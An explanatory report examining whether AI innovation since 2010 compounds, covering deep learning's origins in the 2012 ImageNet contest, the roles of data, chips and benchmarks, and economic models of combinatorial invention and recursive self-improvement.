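# Does AI innovation compound? Deep learning and the expansion of AI since 2010

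## What is being claimed about AI since 2010?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that people need intelligence for, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or writing a program. Since about 2010 it has grown from a research specialty into an industry. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems in daily life, and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the infrastructure behind them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Over 100 independent experts wrote the report, published in February 2026, to survey the evidence for policymakers.

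Most accounts of this growth credit one method, deep learning. A popular version adds that each advance becomes a building block for the next, and that AI progress therefore gets faster. These are three separate claims, but someone who accepts the first can easily accept the other two without examining them.

### Networks, training and compute

A neural network is a program built from many small calculating units, loosely inspired by nerve cells and wired together in layers. Each unit, or neuron, takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a "weight", adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after applying a rule such as replacing negative totals with zero. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −1, the total is −2, so the neuron passes on zero. If the second weight were 0.2, it would pass on 1.6. The network's abilities depend on its weights, and a large network has billions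 of them.

A computer sets those weights automatically through training. It runs the network on an example, compares the output with the right answer, and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the error smaller. For the largest models, it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text and the right answer is whatever came next, so people don't have to label anything at this stage.

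A neural network is "deep" when it has many layers between input and output, though researchers have never agreed on how many. In a network for images, the early layers might pick out edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Without the cut-off inside each neuron, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. Deep learning means training deep neural networks to do a task using data instead of hand-written rules.

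Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It grows roughly with the number of weights times the amount of data, so it rises with both the size of the network and the amount of text. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) reports that the record-setting runs had reached about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2022. A machine doing a billion operations a second would need over 30 million years for that. Developers finish in weeks or months by running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips at once, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A better model can therefore come from a better idea or from more spending, and you can't tell which from the finished product. Recent gains have also come increasingly from further training after the main run and from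 letting a model calculate for longer when someone uses it, so training compute is no longer the whole expense.

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are shared tests with a fixed dataset and a score. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reproduces a table from Anthropic in which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on one benchmark, AutomationBench, and Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. Such scores are convenient but can mislead, because some models' training data included the test questions and many benchmarks cover a narrow set of tasks. As a result, systems often perform worse in real work than in tests, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evaluation gap".

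### The course so far

Frank Rosenblatt devised the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1957. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as having then spent decades as a minority programme that the field's earlier consensus had largely discarded. In 2012 AlexNet, a network for recognising images, began the deep learning era. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the network design on which most language models now run. Large language models followed, trained on vast quantities of text to generate text, and in November 2022 OpenAI's ChatGPT made one available to the general public. According to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released 44 major models in 2026 by 18 November, 12 of them in the last six weeks. Anthropic's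 claims for its models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) include solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, putting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

### Three claims that come apart

The popular account runs these together:

- Deep learning set off the expansion.
- Progress is cumulative, meaning that later work uses the results of earlier work.
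- Progress is self-reinforcing, meaning that its results feed back to increase the resources or the productivity of further research.

A discovery can set off a boom even if no one builds on it. After gold was found in California in 1848, thousands of people came to dig, but one miner's finds didn't help the next miner find more. AI could in principle have expanded the same way, with deep learning's success attracting investment and each company buying improvements by training a larger network than its rivals. Deep learning would then deserve full credit for the expansion, and the claim that AI innovations serve as building blocks for later ones would be mostly wrong.

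Progress can also be cumulative without speeding itself up. Each course of a brick wall rests on the one below, but the wall still rises only as fast as the bricklayer works. Economists describe a less favorable case, in which progress gets harder over time. Lu and colleagues cite estimates that research productivity across the economy halved roughly every thirteen years, before a recent boost from large language models. At that rate, keeping output growing at an even pace requires research effort to double every thirteen years, or grow by about 5.5% a year. Some theories of growth are built to fit this pattern, with research growing exponentially and output growing only steadily. Each new idea may then depend on a hundred old ones, but the field still needs more and more research to maintain its pace.

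Progress can reinforce itself without being cumulative, because one way it feeds back is through money. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes a "flywheel" in which more revenue means more money for compute. A company could sell this year's model, spend the revenue on chips and discard the old design, carrying no technique over. The kind of demand this flywheel needs does exist. According to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, weekly requests to its frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026 (requests aren't revenue, but they are what the company charges for).

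The other channel is the use of AI in AI research. If AI systems do part of the coding and the experiments, the next model arrives sooner, does a larger part, and brings forward the one after that. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this loop (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside investigation of it at one company. The strength of the loop matters a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The fact that researchers reuse each other's work does not by itself imply anything close to that.

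### A stock of 100

In this report, "compounding" means that each gain enlarges the base for the next, so the stock of innovations grows by a steady percentage or faster. People also use the word for anything that accumulates, which causes most of the confusion.

A stock of 100 units of progress that gains 10 units every year reaches 200 after ten years. If it grows by 10% every year instead, it reaches 100 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 259, because the later years add 10% of a larger stock. If the growth rate also rises by one percentage point a year, from 10% in the first year to 19% in the tenth, the stock reaches about 386.

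| After | Adding 10 a year | Growing 10% a year | Growing 10%, then 11%, then 12% … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 years | 120 | 121 | 122 |
| 5 years | 150 | 161 | 176 |
| 10 years | 200 | 259 | 386 |
| 20 years | 300 | 673 | 3,445 |

The wall belongs in the column that adds 10 a year. It is fully cumulative, but its percentage growth falls each year, from 10% in the first to about 5% in the tenth. So the claim that "later work builds on earlier work" is consistent with all three columns.

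The steady 10% column is compounding, but that describes only the shape of the curve, which can have different causes. Progress might feed back into research at just the right strength, which would make the growth self-reinforcing. Or a government might be hiring 10% more researchers every year, each as productive as the last, in which case the growth comes from outside and stops when the hiring stops. Even the rising column could come from a budget that somebody raises faster each year.

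### Telling the paths apart

The curve is usually plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Steady percentage growth makes a straight line, adding a fixed amount makes a line that flattens, and a rising percentage makes one that bends upward. In the early years these lines look alike. After two years the three paths in the table stand at 120, 121 and 122, so a measurement error of two per cent would hide the difference. Telling them apart requires a long run of data or very precise measurements.

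These charts are also hard to judge by eye. Todd plots the combined revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) and says the line looks pretty straight, but revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in the part of 2026 he covers. This rising rate need not reflect a feedback loop, because the total combines OpenAI, growing three- to fourfold a year, with Anthropic, growing about tenfold. If, to use invented starting figures, one company earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns 10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Neither company's growth rate has changed, but the faster-growing one makes up more of the total each year. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing roughly tenfold a year once it earns most of the revenue, which would be an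 acceleration for the industry as a whole.

Whether progress appears to slow also depends on what is plotted. If a model scores 50% on a benchmark, its successor 75% and the next 87.5%, the gains shrink from 25 points to 12.5, which looks like a slowdown. But the error rate falls from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, halving each time, which is a steady percentage change. Both descriptions are correct. A score that can't exceed 100% will always flatten eventually, whatever the technology is doing, so a flattening benchmark is weak evidence that progress has slowed.

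It is also easy to mistake a one-time increase in growth rate for a rate that keeps rising. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* reports that the training compute of record-setting systems doubled every 19.9 months from 1952 to 2009, every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016, and every 8.5 months from 2016 to 2022. This looks like one increase, from about 1.5-fold to about 3.2-fold growth per year, followed by a roughly steady rate, though someone with data only up to 2016 might have projected further increases. The two estimates after 2009 rest on only seven systems each, so the small slowdown between them means little. Because developers buy compute, its faster growth shows that they were spending more or getting cheaper chips, but not whether AI progress contributed to either.

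Showing that AI progress reinforces itself therefore requires both the growth rate and a separate account of the inputs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, includes a test of this kind. As Cotra reports it, the company will count AI as having "dramatically accelerated" progress if two conditions hold. The first is that capabilities are improving, or the company expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the doubling is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. The second condition matters most, because without it a doubling caused only by buying more chips could pass the test.

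A field that doubles its speed and stays there has had a boost from its own results, but its growth rate is no longer rising. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger claim. It means that the growth rate keeps rising even though outside inputs, such as people and chips, stay fixed. Whether a feedback loop achieves this depends on whether researchers' productivity rises faster than the work needed for each doubling of the stock. Suppose that each doubling makes researchers 20% more productive, but the next one takes 30% more work. The feedback helps, but each doubling still takes about 8% longer than the one before (1.3 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.08). If the next doubling takes only 10% more work, each one takes about 8% less time, and the growth rate rises with the same people and chips.

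## What set off the expansion after 2010?

Most histories of the AI boom begin with an image-recognition contest in 2012. A neural network won it by a margin few people expected, and within about two years computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, had switched to deep learning. It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to deep learning, because the network ran on chips built for video games and learned from photographs that another group had spent years labelling.

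### The 2012 contest

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, each labelled with its subject, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her group published in 2009. From 2010, a yearly contest used part of it. Every team trained its program on the same 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, then ran it on test images whose labels the organisers kept back. The organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), explains that programs could make five guesses per image because a photograph might show both a strawberry and an apple but be labelled only "strawberry". A program passed if one guess matched the label, and the top-5 error is the share of images on which none did.

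The winners of 2010 and 2011 used the established method. People chose which measurements of edges and textures a program took from an image, and the program learned from examples only how to turn those measurements into a label. The 2010 winner had an error rate of 28.2%. The 2011 winner barely improved on it, according to *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* in the newsletter Understanding AI, and Li began to wonder whether the dataset was too much for most methods.

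In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the ImageNet competition and had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which used established methods, had 26.2%, so AlexNet made about 42% fewer errors. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network of 650,000 neurons in eight layers, with 60 million weights, whose only input was the colour values of the pixels. Alex Krizhevsky trained it in his bedroom at his parents' house, which took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, consumer gaming cards that cost about $500 each.

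The team got its 15.3% error rate by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which it had first trained on the full ImageNet collection. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's images gave 16.4%, the figure in some later tables, and a single network gave 18.2%. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, so the fairest comparison is 16.4% against 26.2%. The extra data therefore explains at most about one point of the eleven-point lead.

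The result didn't convince everyone immediately. Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher who had doubted neural networks, was at the workshop where Krizhevsky presented it. He recalls in Communications of the ACM that people asked whether the method would work on other tasks and whether other groups could reproduce it. Sceptics and believers both tested this in their laboratories, and within a year or two the evidence was clear. One group, for example, adapted the network to locate objects within a picture and set a record on a different benchmark.

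Deep networks then won the contest year after year. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives winning errors of 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. The organisers then retired this part of the contest. Teams using Fisher vectors, the older technique behind the 2012 runner-up, still performed strongly in every contest up to 2014, but deep networks had moved much further ahead.

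### Mostly old parts

Almost everything in AlexNet was older than the contest, and some of it was decades older.

| Ingredient | What it does | Available from |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Checks every part of an image with the same small filters, so it needs far fewer weights | 1980; trained with backpropagation from 1989 |
| Backpropagation | Works back from the error at the output to find how each weight should change | 1970s; widely known from 1986 |
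| CUDA | Lets programmers run general calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips | 2006 |
| ImageNet | Provides millions of labelled photographs | 2009 |
| Rectified linear unit (ReLU) | Replaces a neuron's negative totals with zero, which speeds up training | 2010 |
| Dropout | Switches off half the neurons in some layers at random during training, so that none can rely on particular others | 2012 |

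Convolutional networks even had a commercial use before 2010. Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs built networks that read handwritten digits, and at one point in the 1990s they read more than 10% of all the cheques deposited in the United States. LeCun's 1998 network had seven layers, one fewer than AlexNet, but only 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many. Such networks performed poorly on larger and more complex images, and most researchers turned to other methods.

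Among other things, they lacked labelled images. Li's earlier dataset had 9,000 images, and she wanted millions for ImageNet. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to select and label them. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small online tasks, cut that to two years.

They also lacked computing power. According to Understanding AI, the two graphics cards were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. Even if the processor were only a hundred times slower, a training run of five to six days would have taken about a year and a half, and the winning entry needed seven networks.

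The early failures also discouraged people from trying. In a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues say that many researchers wrongly concluded that training a deep network from random starting weights was too difficult. Malik remembers a joke that the words "neural networks" in a paper's title made a leading machine learning conference less likely to accept it.

The missing parts came from people with other aims. Li wanted to catalogue every kind of object that people commonly encounter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped that scientists would use CUDA for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration, and CUDA downloads fell for three years after 2009. Nvidia refused when Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto team, asked for a free card and said he had just advised a thousand researchers to buy the company's cards.

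Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained a convolutional network on graphics chips in 2011, and their networks won four image-recognition contests before the Toronto team entered AlexNet in the ImageNet contest. Most of the field didn't adopt such networks after those wins, which suggests that the standing of the ImageNet contest mattered as well as the method.

### Benchmarks, data and chips

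*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) explains why one contest score could change so many minds. The history draws on 45 interviews, archives and an analysis of 90,000 papers. Until the 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave a few elite laboratories large grants with little oversight, and the rival schools of AI had no agreed way to settle which was right. When the field failed to deliver what it had promised, funding dried up.

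In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed awarding grants through contests. The agency would choose a task, researchers would compete on data they hadn't seen, and the most accurate program would win the grant. Everybody would have to share their methods. The first such contest, in speech recognition, took place in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a statistical model that had learned its probabilities from data. The statistical model won narrowly, then won easily the next year, when five more teams were invited. Such contests soon spread to computer vision.

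Koch and Peterson argue that this history prepared the ground for deep learning, and some of the testimony from 2012 supports them. At about that time, reviewers for the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators, saying that because it used neural networks, it gave no insight into how to design a vision system. A ten-point lead on a test that reviewers accept is harder to dismiss. Malik had told Hinton that only results on the real-world datasets they used would persuade vision researchers.

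Benchmarks explain the speed of the change better than its date. DARPA's first contest came 25 years before AlexNet, and through the 1990s and 2000s neural networks were one of several kinds of model with roughly similar accuracy. Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning took over when it did "not because of any major intellectual advancement" but because it gained more than any other method from large datasets and faster chips. They point out that AlexNet had nearly the same design as LeCun's 1989 network but was far larger.

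In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, not because it is better than the alternatives. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) treats AlexNet as an example. The fit between AlexNet and graphics chips was certainly lucky. These chips do many small calculations at once because different parts of a game's picture can be drawn separately, and backpropagation happens to split into small pieces in the same way.

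A lack of affordable hardware had held neural networks back earlier. Bell Labs worked on specialized neural network chips when it was developing networks to read digits, but custom parallel chips were too expensive to be practical. Parallel chips became affordable once gamers' demand for graphics processors led to mass production.

Hooker's idea implies that some other approach might have done better than deep learning if the chips had suited it, which goes further than Koch and Peterson's idea. This is very hard to test, since nobody built those chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can direct the design of hardware too, partly by creating a market for it. That fits the years after 2012, when Nvidia began to design chips specifically for neural networks, but it fits much less well with the years before, when Hinton couldn't get a free graphics card.

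### Was the method needed?

The main objection to both explanations is that data and chips were no use without a method that could exploit them. The contest gives some evidence for this, because every team had the same training images and anyone could buy graphics chips. In 2011 the winner of a smaller contest, on locating objects within ImageNet pictures, had already used a graphics chip to train a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, but no improvement comparable to that of 2012 followed.

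Krizhevsky and colleagues also measured what several parts of their design contributed. On a smaller set of images, a network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times faster than the same network with the usual kind of neuron. If the same ratio held for AlexNet, training it without ReLUs would have taken about a month instead of five or six days, and the team says it could not have experimented with such large networks at that speed. Without dropout, the network overfitted substantially, learning peculiarities of the training images that didn't carry over to new ones. Shifting and mirroring the training images also reduced overfitting, and without this the team would have had to use a much smaller network.

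"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" found that the network's accuracy depended on its depth. Each convolutional layer held no more than 1% of the network's weights, yet removing any of the middle layers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points when the network had only one guess per image. If only the number of weights mattered, removing one of these layers should have made almost no difference.

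These experiments make it unlikely that someone could have enlarged LeCun's old network, run it on the same two cards and won by the same margin in 2012. But they don't show that progress required a deep idea, since a ReLU is a trivial change to a program and dropout takes a few sentences to explain. A team without these techniques might well have reached the same error a few years later on faster graphics chips (GPUs). Krizhevsky and colleagues expected their results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

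So Koch and Peterson are probably right that 2012 brought no major advance in theory. But more data and computing power don't fully explain deep learning's success, since rival methods had access to the same data and chips and gained much less from them. Deep learning keeps improving as data and computing power grow, and by Koch and Peterson's own account that is why it won. Much of the disagreement is about whether to call this property an intellectual advance.

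### Papers, patents and companies

If deep learning set off the expansion, research on it should have taken off around 2012. Koch and Peterson find this pattern in papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018. The rate of new papers on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while research on other methods stayed roughly flat.

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, find that the expansion began before AlexNet (2012). They searched journal articles and books by keyword and sorted 95,840 publications from 1990 to 2015 into three main groups: robotics, symbolic systems (programs that follow hand-written logical rules) and learning systems, which include neural networks. Together, the three groups had fewer than a hundred papers a year at the start, and each had more than a thousand a year by the end. Publications on learning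 systems pulled ahead steadily, particularly after 2009. Researchers outside the United States led this rise, and the American share caught up only around 2013.

The difference in timing comes at least partly from what each study counted. AI researchers usually publish their new methods at conferences, whereas journals also contain much work by people who use those methods in other sciences. Cockburn and colleagues estimate that by the end of 2015, nearly two-thirds of all AI publications were outside computer science. The growth figures below compare papers on learning systems from 2004–2006 with those from 2013–2015.

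| Field | 2004–2006 | 2013–2015 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | 271 | 970 | 258% |
| Biology | 258 | 600 | 133% |
| Medicine | 231 | 516 | 123% |
| Economics | 292 | 423 | 45% |
| Computer science | 3,889 | 4,582 | 18% |
| Mathematics | 417 | 414 | −1% |

Within computer science, papers on symbolic systems grew faster over the same period, by 36%. Someone reading only computer science journals might have concluded that hand-written rules were becoming popular again.

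Patent data are even more sensitive to the definition of AI. Cockburn and colleagues collected 7,347 US patents using the patent office's classes for artificial intelligence and robots, and another 8,640 by searching patent titles for keywords. Removing duplicates left 13,615 patents, so these two reasonable methods agreed on at most about 2,400, fewer than one in five of the total.

Learning systems make up 61% of the papers but only 28% of the patents, among which robotics has the largest share, about 40%. Patents in all three groups grew similarly until 2014, with signs of an upturn for learning in the last few years. This is partly because examiners take years to grant a patent. Even so, these patents alone give little sign that a revolution in neural networks was under way.

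What people call AI has also changed. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* recounts that IBM's speech-recognition group of the 1970s and 1980s didn't regard its work as AI, though DARPA classed its own speech programme as AI. Until recently, people working on neural networks were more likely to call their field machine learning. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and had recovered by the early 2010s, but by then the community was spread across about a dozen specialised meetings instead of two general ones. A count of everything called "AI" will therefore mix new research with old research under a new name. Both sets of papers also end before ChatGPT, so they can help explain how the expansion began but can't measure its present size.

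Company activity is less ambiguous. Google founded its deep learning laboratory, Google Brain, in 2011, before AlexNet won the contest. Within months of the win, Google paid $44 million for a company consisting of Hinton and his two students. Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to start a laboratory, and Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014. By 2022, according to Koch and Peterson, Google, Microsoft and Meta were spending at least $20 billion a year on AI research, while the US government was spending a little over $6 billion. Nvidia's market value rose from less than $10 billion in 2012 to more than $3 trillion by 2024, mainly because of demand for chips to train neural networks.

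### A method of invention

Cockburn and colleagues draw on the economist Zvi Griliches's 1950s study of hybrid corn to explain why they expect an unusually large expansion from deep learning in particular. Breeders could reuse the procedure of crossing selected lines of corn to produce better varieties for different regions, and Griliches called it "the invention of a method of inventing".

Cockburn and colleagues argue that deep learning is both a research method and useful almost everywhere, because so much research involves classifying things or predicting outcomes. Most inventions are not both. An industrial robot welds cars, but it doesn't help anyone invent things. Software that reads brain scans changed how scientists study the brain, but it has little use elsewhere. Their example of deep learning in research is Atomwise, a company that trained neural networks to predict which molecules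 might work as drugs, so that chemists would have fewer candidates to test. When they wrote, no new drug found this way had reached the market.

Their paper counts support half of this idea. Learning methods spread into neuroscience, biology and medicine, as one would expect of a general-purpose tool. But the counts don't show whether biologists who publish papers using neural networks are discovering anything faster than before. Cockburn and colleagues call their findings preliminary and don't trace whether advances in those fields went on to improve AI.

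They also credit the change to a few new algorithms, citing 2006 work by Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. That work prepared a deep network by first training it one layer at a time on unlabelled data. It may have revived interest in deep networks, but AlexNet's designers skipped this step and trained the network that won in 2012 on labelled images alone.

### What "triggered" can mean

If the 2012 result needed the images, the chips and the training methods, dividing the credit into percentages makes no sense, because removing any one of them would have eliminated most of the result. Crediting only the last to arrive doesn't help either, since that was dropout, and nobody thinks dropout alone caused the AI boom.

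The answer depends on the comparison. AlexNet differed from the other 2012 entries in its method, since the images were the same and anyone could buy the graphics cards. It differed from LeCun's 1998 network mostly in data and computing power, since the designs were so alike. The shared benchmark is a large part of why researchers across the field came to accept neural networks within two years, after dismissing them for more than a decade.

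Only the first of these comparisons supports the popular claim that deep learning set off the expansion. Deep learning used existing chips and photographs to produce results that companies wanted to pay for, and most of the money came after those results.

The Toronto team was probably easier to replace than the chips and data it used. Cireşan's group was already winning contests with similar networks, Hinton's laboratory had surprisingly good results in speech recognition in 2009, and the number of journal papers on learning methods had been rising since about the same time. If Krizhevsky had never entered the contest, someone else would probably have shown within a few years that large neural networks worked. Without cheap parallel chips or large labelled datasets, it could have taken much longer.

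## Why might innovation compound, and what could stop it?

AlexNet largely combined existing ideas and technologies in a new way, and many economists think most inventions do the same. They call this recombination. Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press. Thomas Edison came up with a lighting network for homes by combining his light bulb with the method gas companies already used to supply houses.

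The economist Brian Arthur based a general theory of technology on recombination. In 2006, he and Wolfgang Polak wrote that "new technologies are never created from nothing" and that each new one can become a building block for others. The popular account of AI is worded almost identically.

Ideas are easy to build on because using one doesn't use it up. When a laboratory trains a network with backpropagation, the method remains available to everyone else, whereas a miner who takes a gold nugget leaves less for the next miner. Economists call goods like ideas nonrival. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) explores what this implies for growth. Twice as many workers and machines can make twice as many goods from the same designs, so if the designs improve as well, output more than doubles. Growth can therefore compound in principle, though this doesn't establish how strongly.

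### Counting the combinations

Ten components can form 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2) and twenty can form 190, so doubling the components slightly more than quadruples the pairs. If inventors can combine any number of components at once, ten components give 1,013 sets of two or more and twenty give over a million, because each extra component roughly doubles the number of sets.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on long-run innovation, shows what happens if a fixed share of pairs of ideas is useful and each useful pair becomes a new idea to combine with the others. It starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1% are useful, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield about 61 more. After a few more rounds, each round adds far more ideas than existed before it.

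Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a model of economic growth on this process and concluded that people run short of the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones long before they run short of possible ideas. Edison had to try thousands of materials before he found one that worked as a filament, and each trial took time and money.

The table below starts from the essay's 100 ideas and 1% success rate, and varies only how many pairs people can test.

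| Round | Every pair tested | 5,000 tests a round | 20 tests a round per existing idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 149 | 149 | 120 |
| 2 | 210 | 199 | 144 |
| 4 | 607 | 299 | 207 |
| 6 | 18,888 | 399 | 299 |
| 10 | about 8 × 10³³ | 599 | 619 |

With 5,000 tests a round, researchers can test every pair in the first round but not in any later round. From the second round on, they find 50 ideas a round, however many pairs are waiting. By the tenth round, 129,151 pairs are untested, and growth has slowed from 34% in the second round to 9%.

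In the last column, testing grows with the stock of ideas, which produces steady growth of 20% a round. According to the essay, growth in Weitzman's model is steady because technologies earn income, people spend part of it on research, and the number of possible combinations stops mattering when nobody could test them all. If one test cost $1 million, the entire US GDP of 2020 could have paid for 21 million tests, more than enough for the sixth round but not for the seventh, which needs more than 150 million.

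### A plateau and then an explosion

The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the things that people could make next from what they already have the "adjacent possible". Before anyone had developed rockets, for example, nobody could have built a space station. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study a formula that turns this idea into a count (TAP stands for "theory of the adjacent possible"):

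Mₜ₊₁ = (1 − μ)Mₜ + α₂C(Mₜ, 2) + α₃C(Mₜ, 3) + …

- Mₜ is the number of objects at step t. They could be tools, patents or songs.
- μ is the share of objects that disappear at each step, as harness shops did when cars replaced carriages.
- C(Mₜ, 2) is the number of pairs, C(Mₜ, 3) the number of sets of three, and so on up to the set of all the objects.
- α₂ is the share of pairs that produce a new object in one step, and α₃ is the same for sets of three. These success rates usually get smaller along the line, because joining more things is harder.

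If every combination works and nothing disappears, two objects become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸.

Lower success rates produce a long plateau before rapid growth. Suppose 1% of combinations work in each step. Two objects form only one combination, so the first new object takes about 100 steps. Three objects form four combinations, so the next takes about 25 steps. With four objects there are eleven combinations and the wait is about nine steps, and with five there are 26 and the wait is about four. Each new object at least doubles the number of combinations, which at least halves the next wait. When Cortês and colleagues run the equation itself, which lets fractions of an object accumulate, the total passes ten billion after 85 steps.

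The timing depends almost entirely on the success rates. If only 0.01% of combinations work, the same explosion takes 7,800 steps. In another set of runs, each extra component in a combination divides the success rate by some factor. The explosion comes after 18 steps if that factor is 10, after 144 steps if it is 100, and after 1,392 steps if it is 1,000. These rates are assumptions, so we can't use the equation to date a real explosion.

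*Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) proves that in a version with random successes and losses, the stock always either explodes or dies out, so steady growth can't last. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a model of this kind to explain the Industrial Revolution, arguing that people combining and modifying goods were bound to produce a very long period of slow growth and then a takeoff.

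But *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that income per person has grown at a steady rate for the past hundred years. Cortês and colleagues allow for this in one variant of the equation, which adds improvements that people make to a single object without combining it with anything. On their own, these improvements produce steady percentage growth. With improvements at 1% a step and combinations succeeding one time in a million, the stock grows smoothly for about 200 steps and then explodes without warning in the curve. A century of steady growth is therefore consistent with the theory, but so is nearly any other history, which makes the theory hard to test with growth curves.

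The equation also has no term for research effort. Cortês and colleagues leave for future work a version in which the number of inventors limits growth. The equation's success rates depend on how many things people combine at once, but not on how many already exist. This assumption matters a great deal, even if we consider only pairs. Going from 100 ideas to 200 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 19,900. If the success rate stays at 1%, the yield rises from about 50 new ideas to 199. If the rate halves to 0.5%, the yield only doubles, so the stock grows by the same percentage as before. If the rate falls to 0.25%, the yield stays at about 50.

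### Chicken ice cream

Success rates might well fall, because most combinations are worthless. When the economist Paul Romer gave an early seminar on the enormous number of possible combinations, his colleague George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of them weren't "like chicken ice cream". In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) builds this objection into a model in which ideas are recipes of varying quality and people use only the best recipe they have found.

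Suppose half as many recipes reach each extra point of quality. About one recipe in 1,024 then scores ten points or more. Ten ingredients make 1,024 possible recipes (counting every set, even the empty one), so the best probably scores about ten. Twenty ingredients make over a million recipes, and the best scores about twenty. A thousandfold increase in the number of recipes has only doubled the quality of the best one. In Jones's model, productivity therefore grows at the same percentage rate as the number of ingredients researchers have worked through, so steady growth requires a combinatorial explosion in the number of recipes. The number of ingredients grows because population growth adds researchers.

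Jones's model assumes that researchers can evaluate all those recipes. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* objects that this works only if sorting through combinations takes almost no resources. Otherwise growth slows, because research budgets can't keep up when the number of combinations doubles with every new ingredient. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that the mind does much of this sorting unaided, since useless combinations never occurred to him. AI might sort better than the mind does, and deep learning already narrows the list of molecules that chemists need to test. The essay also describes a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, who doubt that AI can remove the limit permanently. With 266 ideas, there are about 10⁸⁰ possible combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

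### Two centuries of patents

*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) tested the recombination view on US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new. One code covers testing materials with superconductors that work above a certain temperature. There are about 161,000 such codes, and when the patent office creates one, it also adds it to earlier patents that used the technology. The paper treats each code as a component and each patent's set of codes as a combination. A patent with exactly the same codes as an earlier one counts as reusing an existing combination.

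The study found that 77% of all patents have at least two codes. Almost half had only one in the 19th century, but that share had fallen to about 12% by the time of the study. About 60% of patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, while the other 40% reused an existing one, and this split hardly changed in almost two hundred years.

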